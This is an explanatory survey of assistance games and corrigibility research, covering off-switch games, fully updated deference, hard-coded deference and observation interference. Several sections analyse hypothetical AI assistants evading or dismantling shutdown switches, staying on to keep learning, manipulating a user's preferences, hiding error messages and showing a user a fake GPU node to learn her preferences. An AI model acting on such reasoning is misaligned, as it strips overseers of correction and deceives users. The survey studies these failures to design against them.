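The choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β leave two kinds of ambiguity. One is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

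R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ. She gets a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the changes cancel and the optimal policies stay the same in every environment.

The other kind arises when the reward depends on how an action turns out. Suppose the owner also gets 1 point when the pot fills and loses 9 when the machine jams. With one jam in ten, these average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so they don't affect her choices and no robot could detect them. If the machine ages and jams half the time, they average −4. An owner with θ = 15 would then value starting the machine at 2.75 instead of 6.75, and instant coffee would be the better choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that after such a change in the environment, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount for every action whose consequences have changed.

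In an unchanged environment, almost every kind of data they study is enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception. If a person always ranks a filter cup above an instant one, and either above no cup at all, the robot learns the order but not the sizes of the gaps, so it can't tell whether a filter cup is worth the risk of a jam. Boltzmann-rational comparisons are more informative because the person makes fewer mistakes when the gap is large. This advantage depends heavily on the person's errors following the formula exactly.

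Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each excludes some rewards that the other allows. But most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues, like Amin and Singh, suggest collecting data from several environments.

### People who are still learning what they like

In the standard assistance game, the person fully knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts. In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another. Only the person sees the payout. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

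If the person already knows the best arm and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can simply pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its total regret stays finite however long they play. Without such an adviser, no bandit algorithm can guarantee finite regret for every set of payouts, because regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same rule can fail when the person is still learning what she likes. Suppose coffee reliably gives someone 0.5 units of enjoyment, and a new tea gives 1 unit seven times in ten and otherwise nothing. Her first cup of tea gives her nothing. If she always orders whatever has the best average so far, she never orders tea again. A robot that treats her orders as settled preferences keeps serving coffee, and she loses 0.2 units per drink on average. A robot that knows she is learning can do better by bringing her every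 drink again at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serving her most frequent order. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average regret goes to zero if she orders the drink with the best average so far more often than any other.

The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" sticks with an arm after a payout and switches at random after a failure. Alone, she never stops wasting a fixed share of her pulls. But the robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last pull paid out, so it can run the best bandit algorithm as if it saw the payouts. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, she and the robot together had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone.

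Chan and colleagues trained robots by reinforcement learning for several simulated learners and measured how much total reward each robot added.

| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
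| noisy preference for arms that might be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what she wanted was worse than no robot for four of the five learners. It mistakes her early experiments for firm preferences and then denies her the experience that would correct them. Even a robot with the right model slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, because its training was only approximate and that learner had almost nothing to gain from help. A robot trained for the learner in the first row helped all four weaker learners, so the model of learning doesn't always have to be exact. None of these learners was a real person, and the game has no states that change over time.

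### Biases that help and biases that mislead

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) altered the Bellman update one part at a time to simulate people who know what they want but pursue it badly. Lowering the discount factor made a simulated person short-sighted, and shifting probability towards good outcomes made her optimistic. Other changes made her overestimate her control over events or care mainly about the best moment of an experience. The robot then inferred her reward by Bayes' rule.

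When the robot knew the bias exactly, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In small random environments, every bias was, at some strength, more informative than rationality, except one based on people's distorted perception of gains and losses. This is because rational people with different wants often do the same thing. When choices are noisy, an owner who values a filter cup at 8 will sometimes choose instant, while one who values it at 8,000 practically never will.

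A driving simulation shows the same effect. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars no matter how much she cares about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake. With four possible rewards, the robot got about half the information it needed to identify the right one by watching the most short-sighted driver, and almost none by watching the driver with the longest planning horizon.

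The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. On a grid, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that makes the standard assumption that she is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, concludes that she values the two almost equally. In some simulations, this assumption led to worse estimates than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. The robot often did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and even confusing two forms of short-sightedness was better than assuming noisy rationality. These results come from simulated people with one bias each, but real people have several at once.

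An assistant can also try to infer the bias during the task. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the assistant recommends actions and the person decides. The model assumes that she first picks an action herself, then chooses between it and the recommended one by the Boltzmann formula, using her biased view of their values. A refusal is therefore evidence about both her wants and her biases. If a tourist rejects a museum across town, she may dislike museums or may not want to change her route that much. Suggesting a museum around the corner would help the assistant tell which. The assistant keeps a joint belief about her rewards and biases, and plans its advice partly to learn from her response.

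In one test, simulated tourists chose from 100 sights for a day trip, and about half refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From the eighteenth interaction onwards, tourists with the assistant had better trips than tourists whose trips were planned by systems that had first learned the reward. Assistants that assumed everyone had this bias, or that nobody had it, did worse than the one that inferred who had it. In a second test, the simulated person managed stocks of three products and was too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. She earned 124 points alone and 186 with advice, close to the 188 earned by a system that knew the true reward and made every decision.

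De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of their assistant's advantage to the person's ability to reject bad advice, since its inferences were only slightly better than those of the other assistants. The simulated people also followed the assistant's own model, with a known list of possible biases. That list is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and the experiments don't test what happens if it is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could help an assistant exploit those biases and weaken the person's control.

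### Incomplete and changing preferences

A person may also have no definite ranking for the assistant to discover. Her preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between such options will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently each time. People who compare chatbot answers for training data are usually forced to choose in this way, since they cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

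Suppose a person has to choose between a job near her family and a more interesting one far away, and picks each half the time. The Boltzmann formula implies that the two jobs are worth the same to her. If a higher salary then made the distant job worth 3 units more, the formula with β = 1 would predict that she chooses it 95 per cent of the time. But if she has no common scale for comparing family and interesting work, she may still choose each job about half the time.

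Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but drop the requirement that the human can rank all the options. A common way to do this is to let θ stand for a set of utility functions, so that one option counts as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The assistant can then act alone where the functions agree and ask the human where they don't.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it still has to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which doesn't scale. How serious this is depends on the task. A kitchen robot would seldom have to ask, but a content moderation system, Spizzirri's example, constantly faces conflicts between free expression and safety. Spizzirri also argues that assuming people have a utility function at all is a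 moral commitment presented as a modelling choice.

The paper's other objection is that values change meaning as AI changes the world. An assistant may learn to get people's consent before important actions, but people may later become so used to it that they approve things they would once have refused. Spizzirri sees the danger in a specification that has stopped updating. The assistant in an assistance game keeps updating its belief about θ, but the designers fixed its list of possible rewards, its prior and its model of the person in advance. If the person comes to care about something that isn't on the list, the assistant's Bayesian updates will still settle on a reward that is on it.

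Designers can respond by making θ richer, so that it includes the human's biases, several utility functions, or tastes that change according to a transition rule. This is better than leaving the robot confidently wrong. In the example of the two coffee drinkers, a robot that ignores optimism would conclude that a filter cup is worth 8 to both. But every addition creates new explanations for the same behaviour and makes planning harder.

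Changing tastes add a further difficulty because the assistant can cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement, sees her buy the product, and infers that she likes it. Her wants may have changed, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement while her wants stayed the same. Both explanations predict the same purchases. If the system assigns even a small probability to the first, steering her towards wants that are easy to satisfy may increase its expected reward.

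### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant could avoid these inferences by making the person more able to do whatever she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, formalise this idea with empowerment, a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next. In state s it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of her actions, S′ is the state at the end of it, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose A. The mutual information I measures how much knowing her actions would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A person who can get to eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a person who cannot move has none.

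Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person and only the assistant can move them. They compared this assistant with others that inferred her goal from her movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
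| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. When inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress.

In a second experiment, 20 people played a spacecraft-landing game with a copilot program that could override their controls. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included a small bonus for this variation, and 17 per cent without it. The copilot had learned to steady the craft. Its training also rewarded successful landings, although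 it wasn't given the landing site's location.

Counting every reachable state gives credit for options the person would never use, and it becomes impractical in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with effective empowerment,

E[ I(a₀ᴴ; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(a₁ᴴ; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(a₂ᴴ; s⁺ | s₂) + … ]

where aₜᴴ is her action at step t and s⁺ is a state at some random later time. The calculation uses the way she actually behaves rather than the way that would give her most control. To estimate it, a neural network learns to match situations with the states that later followed from them, once with her action as an input and once without. The difference between the two scores shows how much her action mattered, and the assistant receives it as a reward.

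The paper also proves that the human's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of effective empowerment. This holds if she is Boltzmann-rational, can reach every state and is equally likely to have any of a wide range of goals, and if γ is close enough to 1. The guarantee covers only the average over those goals, so it doesn't protect a person with one particular goal.

In the cooking game Overcooked, the method scored higher than the alternatives in all three kitchens when it assisted a program that imitated human players.

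| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference assistant did no better than random actions in two of the three kitchens, so beating it is weak evidence of how a well-designed assistance game would compare.

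An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment can work against them when getting what they want means giving up options. In the landing game, a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus kept the craft hovering, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage the couple from having a child for that reason. The method also needs to observe the person's actions, and an assistant that can limit its own observations may find ways to raise its score without helping the person. If the sign of the objective were reversed, the same program would reduce a chosen person's control.

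Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In the failed trials on the grid, an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal, because that gives the person one more place to go.

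## Why uncertainty can make an assistant accept correction

When an assistant's model of a person is wrong, the person's last remedy may be to switch the assistant off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. As Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an assistant that is unsure what the person wants can have an incentive to let the person switch it off.

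### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. It can act at once without consulting her, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its third option is to propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the assistant off. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth

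E[ max(U, 0) ]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to the value of a free question, with her decision as the answer.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone (U = +10) and a 40 per cent chance that she needs one of them for her taxes (U = −20). Throwing them out has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Proposing it first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot if she needs one of the papers.

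The result holds however confident the assistant is, but the incentive to ask first shrinks as its confidence grows. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

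The robot benefits from waiting only if her decision depends on U. If lightning might switch the robot off, it would learn nothing about the papers by waiting for the storm to pass. Waiting would then be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better of acting and switching off.

### Trust in her judgement

People also make mistakes, so suppose the owner presses the wrong button 30 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. If the robot is certain that she wants the papers gone, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, but throwing them out at once is worth 10.

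| | Act | Switch off | Let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot unsure, owner never errs | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Robot unsure, owner errs 30% of the time | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Robot certain that U = +10, owner errs 30% of the time | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot should therefore defer only if it is still uncertain about what the person wants and has some trust in her judgement. At this error rate, it should let her decide only when it puts the probability that she wants the papers gone between about 46 and 82 per cent. Below that range it should leave them alone, and above that range it should throw them out without asking.

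When the assistant is already confident, a very small error rate is enough to make acting without asking the better choice. Neth points out that the assistant may mishear the person even if she never makes a mistake. If the assistant in the second hotel example mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e, asking first is worth 40.5 − 41e. Booking without asking is then better once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

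*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also studies people who sometimes choose the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational person instead. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| P(C)

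Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the assistant would have done on its own. The first term is what the assistant gains by waiting because her decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose by waiting if her decision were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so Δ is negative and the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

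*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to an assistant that learns what a person wants from examples of her preferences. When her rationality is limited, the assistant stays under her control only if it represents its own uncertainty. An assistant whose model outputs a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, belongs in the last row of the table.

Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

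### When disobedience serves her better

In the off-switch game, the person can only veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where she orders an action in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow the order or do something else. The robot learns θ from her orders, which may contain mistakes.

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the human's orders. The optimal robot takes the action that is best on average under its belief about her objective, and Milli and colleagues prove that it never earns less than the obedient robot in expectation. The two robots behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. With enough experience, the optimal robot follows an order only when the order is the best action. In the long run, it can improve more on the orders of someone who errs often, but it learns her objective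 more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

This proof assumes that the robot has the right model. Suppose a coffee robot believes that its owner cares only about strength, so it assumes that the best cup for her is either the strongest or the weakest. She orders the medium one, the only one without milk. No preference about strength would make that cup the best, so a robot that acts on its estimate of θ won't bring it, however often she asks. In simulations with 10 possible actions, robots whose models left out some of what the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could earn less than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models contained irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage. Designers who are unsure what matters to someone should therefore err on the side of including extra features.

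Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the human's orders most probable, with no prior. This robot follows her first order whenever some θ could make that order the best action. It can therefore obey for a trial period and check whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

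Another advantage of the maximum likelihood estimate is that a wrong β doesn't change the robot's actions. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and θ, so the error only scales the robot's estimate of θ by a constant factor. A wrong β can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, because β determines how much weight it gives the human's orders relative to its prior.

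### A faulty reward and a working switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies an error that a robot cannot notice. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and the person tells the robot what to do. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has flipped a sign, so the risky action seems to be worth 2 if θ = 0 and 54 if θ = 1.

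The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, because that action looks better than the safe one for either value of θ. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, no strategy of hers can bring the average above zero. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond to it, because it treats her command as evidence about θ and has no reason to stop under any value of θ.

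If the designers program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it has inferred, the human can order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one. This earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the robot still uses its faulty reward to choose everything else, so it will take a route where the switch is out of reach if that leads to the same outcome. Carey considers two fixes, both of which reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the working robots shut down too. If it exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, the robot is indifferent to shutting down, and a tiny gain from using the switch's parts for something else is enough to make it dismantle the switch.

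The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's belief about θ is correct given the evidence. A wrong prior has the same effect as a wrong reward function. Even Milli's test can fail. A robot whose model doesn't distinguish shutting down from some harmful alternative will pass the test by predicting the human's orders perfectly, and then keep choosing the harmful alternative.

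Carey argues that people need an off switch most when other parts of the system have failed, so the switch should not depend on those parts. The alternative is a small module whose code engineers can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove or evade it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends it to 100 rounds. ("Corrigible" systems let people correct them or shut them down.) The robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth +1, but doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot infers that a is bad, but 99 rounds remain and b might be good, so it stays on and proposes b. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", solves this. The person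 would now say "wait" if another action were worth trying, so the robot can infer from "switch off" that no other action is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, develops this into a general objection in the essay *Problem of fully updated deference*.

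Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and no outcome is good for more than one of them. It starts on the first, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. If it picks one of the other two, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Suppose the programmers, working without it, would achieve 60 per cent of what is possible under the true goal. Letting them switch it off is then worth 0.6, compared with an expected 0.5 from guessing. But the AI may also be able to avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a value of 1.

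Once an assistant has learned everything its model allows about the human's objective, it gains nothing more by deferring to the human. Even before then, an assistant that expects to learn the objective later has a reason to stay switched on.

Losing this uncertainty does no harm if the AI ends up with the right goal, since nobody would want to switch it off. But if the true goal was never among its candidates, the AI settles on a wrong one and treats people's attempts to edit its prior as obstacles. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, gives a deliberately absurd example in which every candidate goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and the AI is unsure only which colour people like best. It has a reason to consult people only until it learns the colour. In Gleave's milder example, an assistant convinced that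 someone loves vanilla ice cream may hear her beg for chocolate and conclude that she is biased against admitting what she likes.

Yudkowsky argues that giving the AI doubts it can never resolve would not make it accept correction. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about the true goal, their reaching for the off switch reveals nothing about it either. Such doubts also have no effect on what the AI does, because it maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. To accept correction, it would need to believe that its conclusions are wrong even after taking that belief into account, and Yudkowsky knows of no way to formalise this.

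### Russell's replies

Russell replied in the same blog post that an AI can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero, so they should start from a broad prior. If the true goal is missing from that prior but the AI learns one that delivers 99.9 per cent of the same value, people are still probably far better off than without the AI. Russell also argues that "keep observing" is itself an action. Nobody has a reason to object to it if it is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line, the off-switch theorem applies and the AI will ask permission.

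Yudkowsky responds that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would leave the AI far from human values at that point. Even a perfect rule would not produce an AI that lets people switch it off, although they would have no need to. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

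A broad prior over possible rewards makes an assistant less likely to become confident of a wrong one, but this can still happen if its model of how people choose is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this error can't be detected from behaviour alone. Designers also can't easily check whether they have reached 99.9 per cent, because the error may appear only when conditions change. Russell's point about observing is stronger, but it depends on the theorem, which assumes a rational person. An AI that expects the person to refuse by mistake may do better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask.

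The severity of such failures is a separate question. In Freedman and Gleave's games, the robots that ignored a shutdown command usually paused or asked about something else, and were unlikely to take the action the human had just rejected.

### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems will usually have settled goals, in which case uncertainty gives them little reason to defer. Several recent proposals therefore build deference into the objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for violating any of the others.

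In a simplified version with two objectives, the robot gets 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without approval, in addition to the value of the task. If it is certain that the papers should go but expects the owner to err 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 107 points and acting −90. Nayebi proves that in the full version the assistant waits for approval however irrational the person is. The proof also covers assistants with private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such information can otherwise lead an assistant to bypass even a rational person.

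In the one-round game, this assistant asks before every action. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, and call it "practically useless". Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can still do harm on average. To rule that out, the person must stop every action she expects to be harmful, so preventing harm depends on her judgement.

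The guarantees weaken when the designers must train the five objectives from data. In a single round, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the assistant's planning. Nayebi's proof that the assistant does more good than harm over many rounds requires even its worst safe step to be worth as much as the best possible one, which will rarely be true in real tasks. If an attacker may have rewritten the assistant, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, although an auditor can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

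Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design starting from a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He showed that an agent with ordinary preferences, if it is discriminating enough to be useful, will often prefer either that its shutdown button be pressed or that it not be pressed, and will try to bring that about. Their solution gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task outweighs it. Thornley himself proposes an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, which therefore has no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. This agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective either.

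An absolute rule would also make the self-driving car obey the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead requires an agent to shut down on request only in specified circumstances. This would let the car ignore the toddler, but if the car has to judge whether those circumstances hold, a fault in its model could again stop the switch from working.

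## When the human and the assistant see different things

In the assistance games described so far, both players see the whole state of the world, and only θ is hidden from the assistant. Real assistants and their users often see different things. An assistant may search the web and return only a summary, or read 100,000 lines of code that its user will never open. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant with exactly the same objective as the person it helps will sometimes have a reason to hide things from her.

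### Private observations

A partially observable assistance game adds three elements to the original eight. Ωᴴ is the set of observations the person might receive, Ωᴬ is the assistant's set, and a rule

O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both players' actions. Each player now acts on its own history of observations and actions, and the person also knows θ. Since the assistant's action appears in the rule, the assistant can influence what the person sees.

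Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the easy reduction to a POMDP with a single decision-maker no longer works, because that decision-maker would also have to track each player's private history. The person can no longer calculate the assistant's belief about θ either, because she hasn't seen all the evidence behind it. The game is then as hard as a general decentralised POMDP, unless the players share all their observations, which turns it back into an ordinary POMDP.

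### What counts as interference

Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who has A could produce B from it, by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing the state. An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person a more informative signal. A robot that blocks the person's view because it is carrying a sofa is not interfering, since putting the sofa down would also change the state of the world.

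Suppose an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can install it silently, or it can turn on logging first so that the person sees whether the installation worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. After a silent installation, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and earns nothing. With logging, she runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns on logging, even though this shows her its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can reward a system for hiding error messages because people then rate its work more highly.

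### Hiding options that won't work

The result changes if the assistant knows something that the person doesn't. In another example, the person lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. She can see which of the ten existing versions are available, but only the assistant can see which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can hide any versions from her list before she picks one to install. Suppose four are available and one of those is compatible. She picks the right version one time in four from the full list, and every time if the assistant hides the incompatible ones.

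Hiding a version is interference, because anybody with the full list could cross out the same version herself. Yet every optimal policy pair in this game requires it. This seems to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, which says that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, because she can ignore it. The person in this game could also cross out versions and act as if she had seen the shorter list, but only the assistant knows which ones to cross out.

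If the assistant has no private information, the person can work out what it would have hidden, and Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal policy pair then involves no interference. The same is true if the assistant can send the person messages that convey everything it has observed, since it can tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

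Comparing whole policies instead of individual actions resolves the contradiction. If the person knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions will work, which she can't learn from the full list. She couldn't produce the short list from the full one, so the policy does not interfere, even though its individual actions do. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without interference at the policy level. This extends the classic theorem to two cooperating players.

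The policy-level definition also covers physical actions. Suppose an assistant knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle in front of the person would show her that it's locked without changing anything, so an assistant that doesn't try it counts as interfering.

### Disguising a choice to learn what she wants

The theorems about optimal pairs assume that the person's behaviour fits the assistant's perfectly. A person who simply takes the best option in front of her may reveal little about what she wants, and the assistant can then learn more by changing what she sees.

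Suppose the human has to choose between two nodes of a computing cluster for a small job. Some nodes are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) from either AMD or Intel. Getting the kind she prefers, GPU or CPU, is worth 1 for this job and 10 for a later job, when the assistant will choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. If her two options are both CPU nodes, her decision shows only whether she prefers AMD or Intel, which doesn't help the assistant. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of them looks like a GPU node, and her decision then shows whether she prefers GPU or CPU nodes.

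If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the accurate display earns 1 now and an average of 5 later, because the assistant has to guess. The false display earns an average of 0.5 now, because she doesn't know she is choosing between AMD and Intel, and 10 later.

In principle, she could make the false display unnecessary by choosing the first node whenever she prefers GPUs and the second whenever she prefers CPUs, whatever the two nodes actually are. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because it requires a prior agreement and makes her ignore which of the two nodes she prefers. The more realistic remedy is to let her tell the assistant what she prefers. If she and the assistant can both send messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if she takes everything she sees at face value. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because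 she can still answer only by choosing a node.

Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is reasonable before one decision but cumbersome for an assistant that makes many. In their example, though, showing an accurate display and asking a question would yield 11 minus the inconvenience of answering, while showing the false display yields 10.5. The assistant should therefore ask unless the inconvenience exceeds 0.5.

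### Why they don't call it deception

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, even though she is less certain. Her beliefs are calibrated if, for example, things she considers 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time. Suppose half of all choices on the cluster are between two CPU nodes and the assistant disguises all of these choices. Half the GPU nodes on her screen are then fake. If she knew this, she would think a GPU node had a 50 per cent chance of being real, and she would still choose it if she preferred GPUs.

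Few users know their assistant's policy in such detail. If a user believed the display, the assistant would have deliberately caused a false belief, and most people would call that deception. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about any interference and let them override it. This would work well for the list of CUDA versions. On the cluster, a warning that the GPU node is fake would defeat the purpose of showing it.

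### Making a decision easier

An assistant may also have a reason to withhold information from a person who makes mistakes, even if neither of them has private information. Suppose she has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which says only which is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she then chooses it about 98% of the time, for an average value of about 3.93. With the manual, she chooses it about 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, which lowers the average to about 3.86.

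| What she reads | Apparent difference | Chance of a mistake | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

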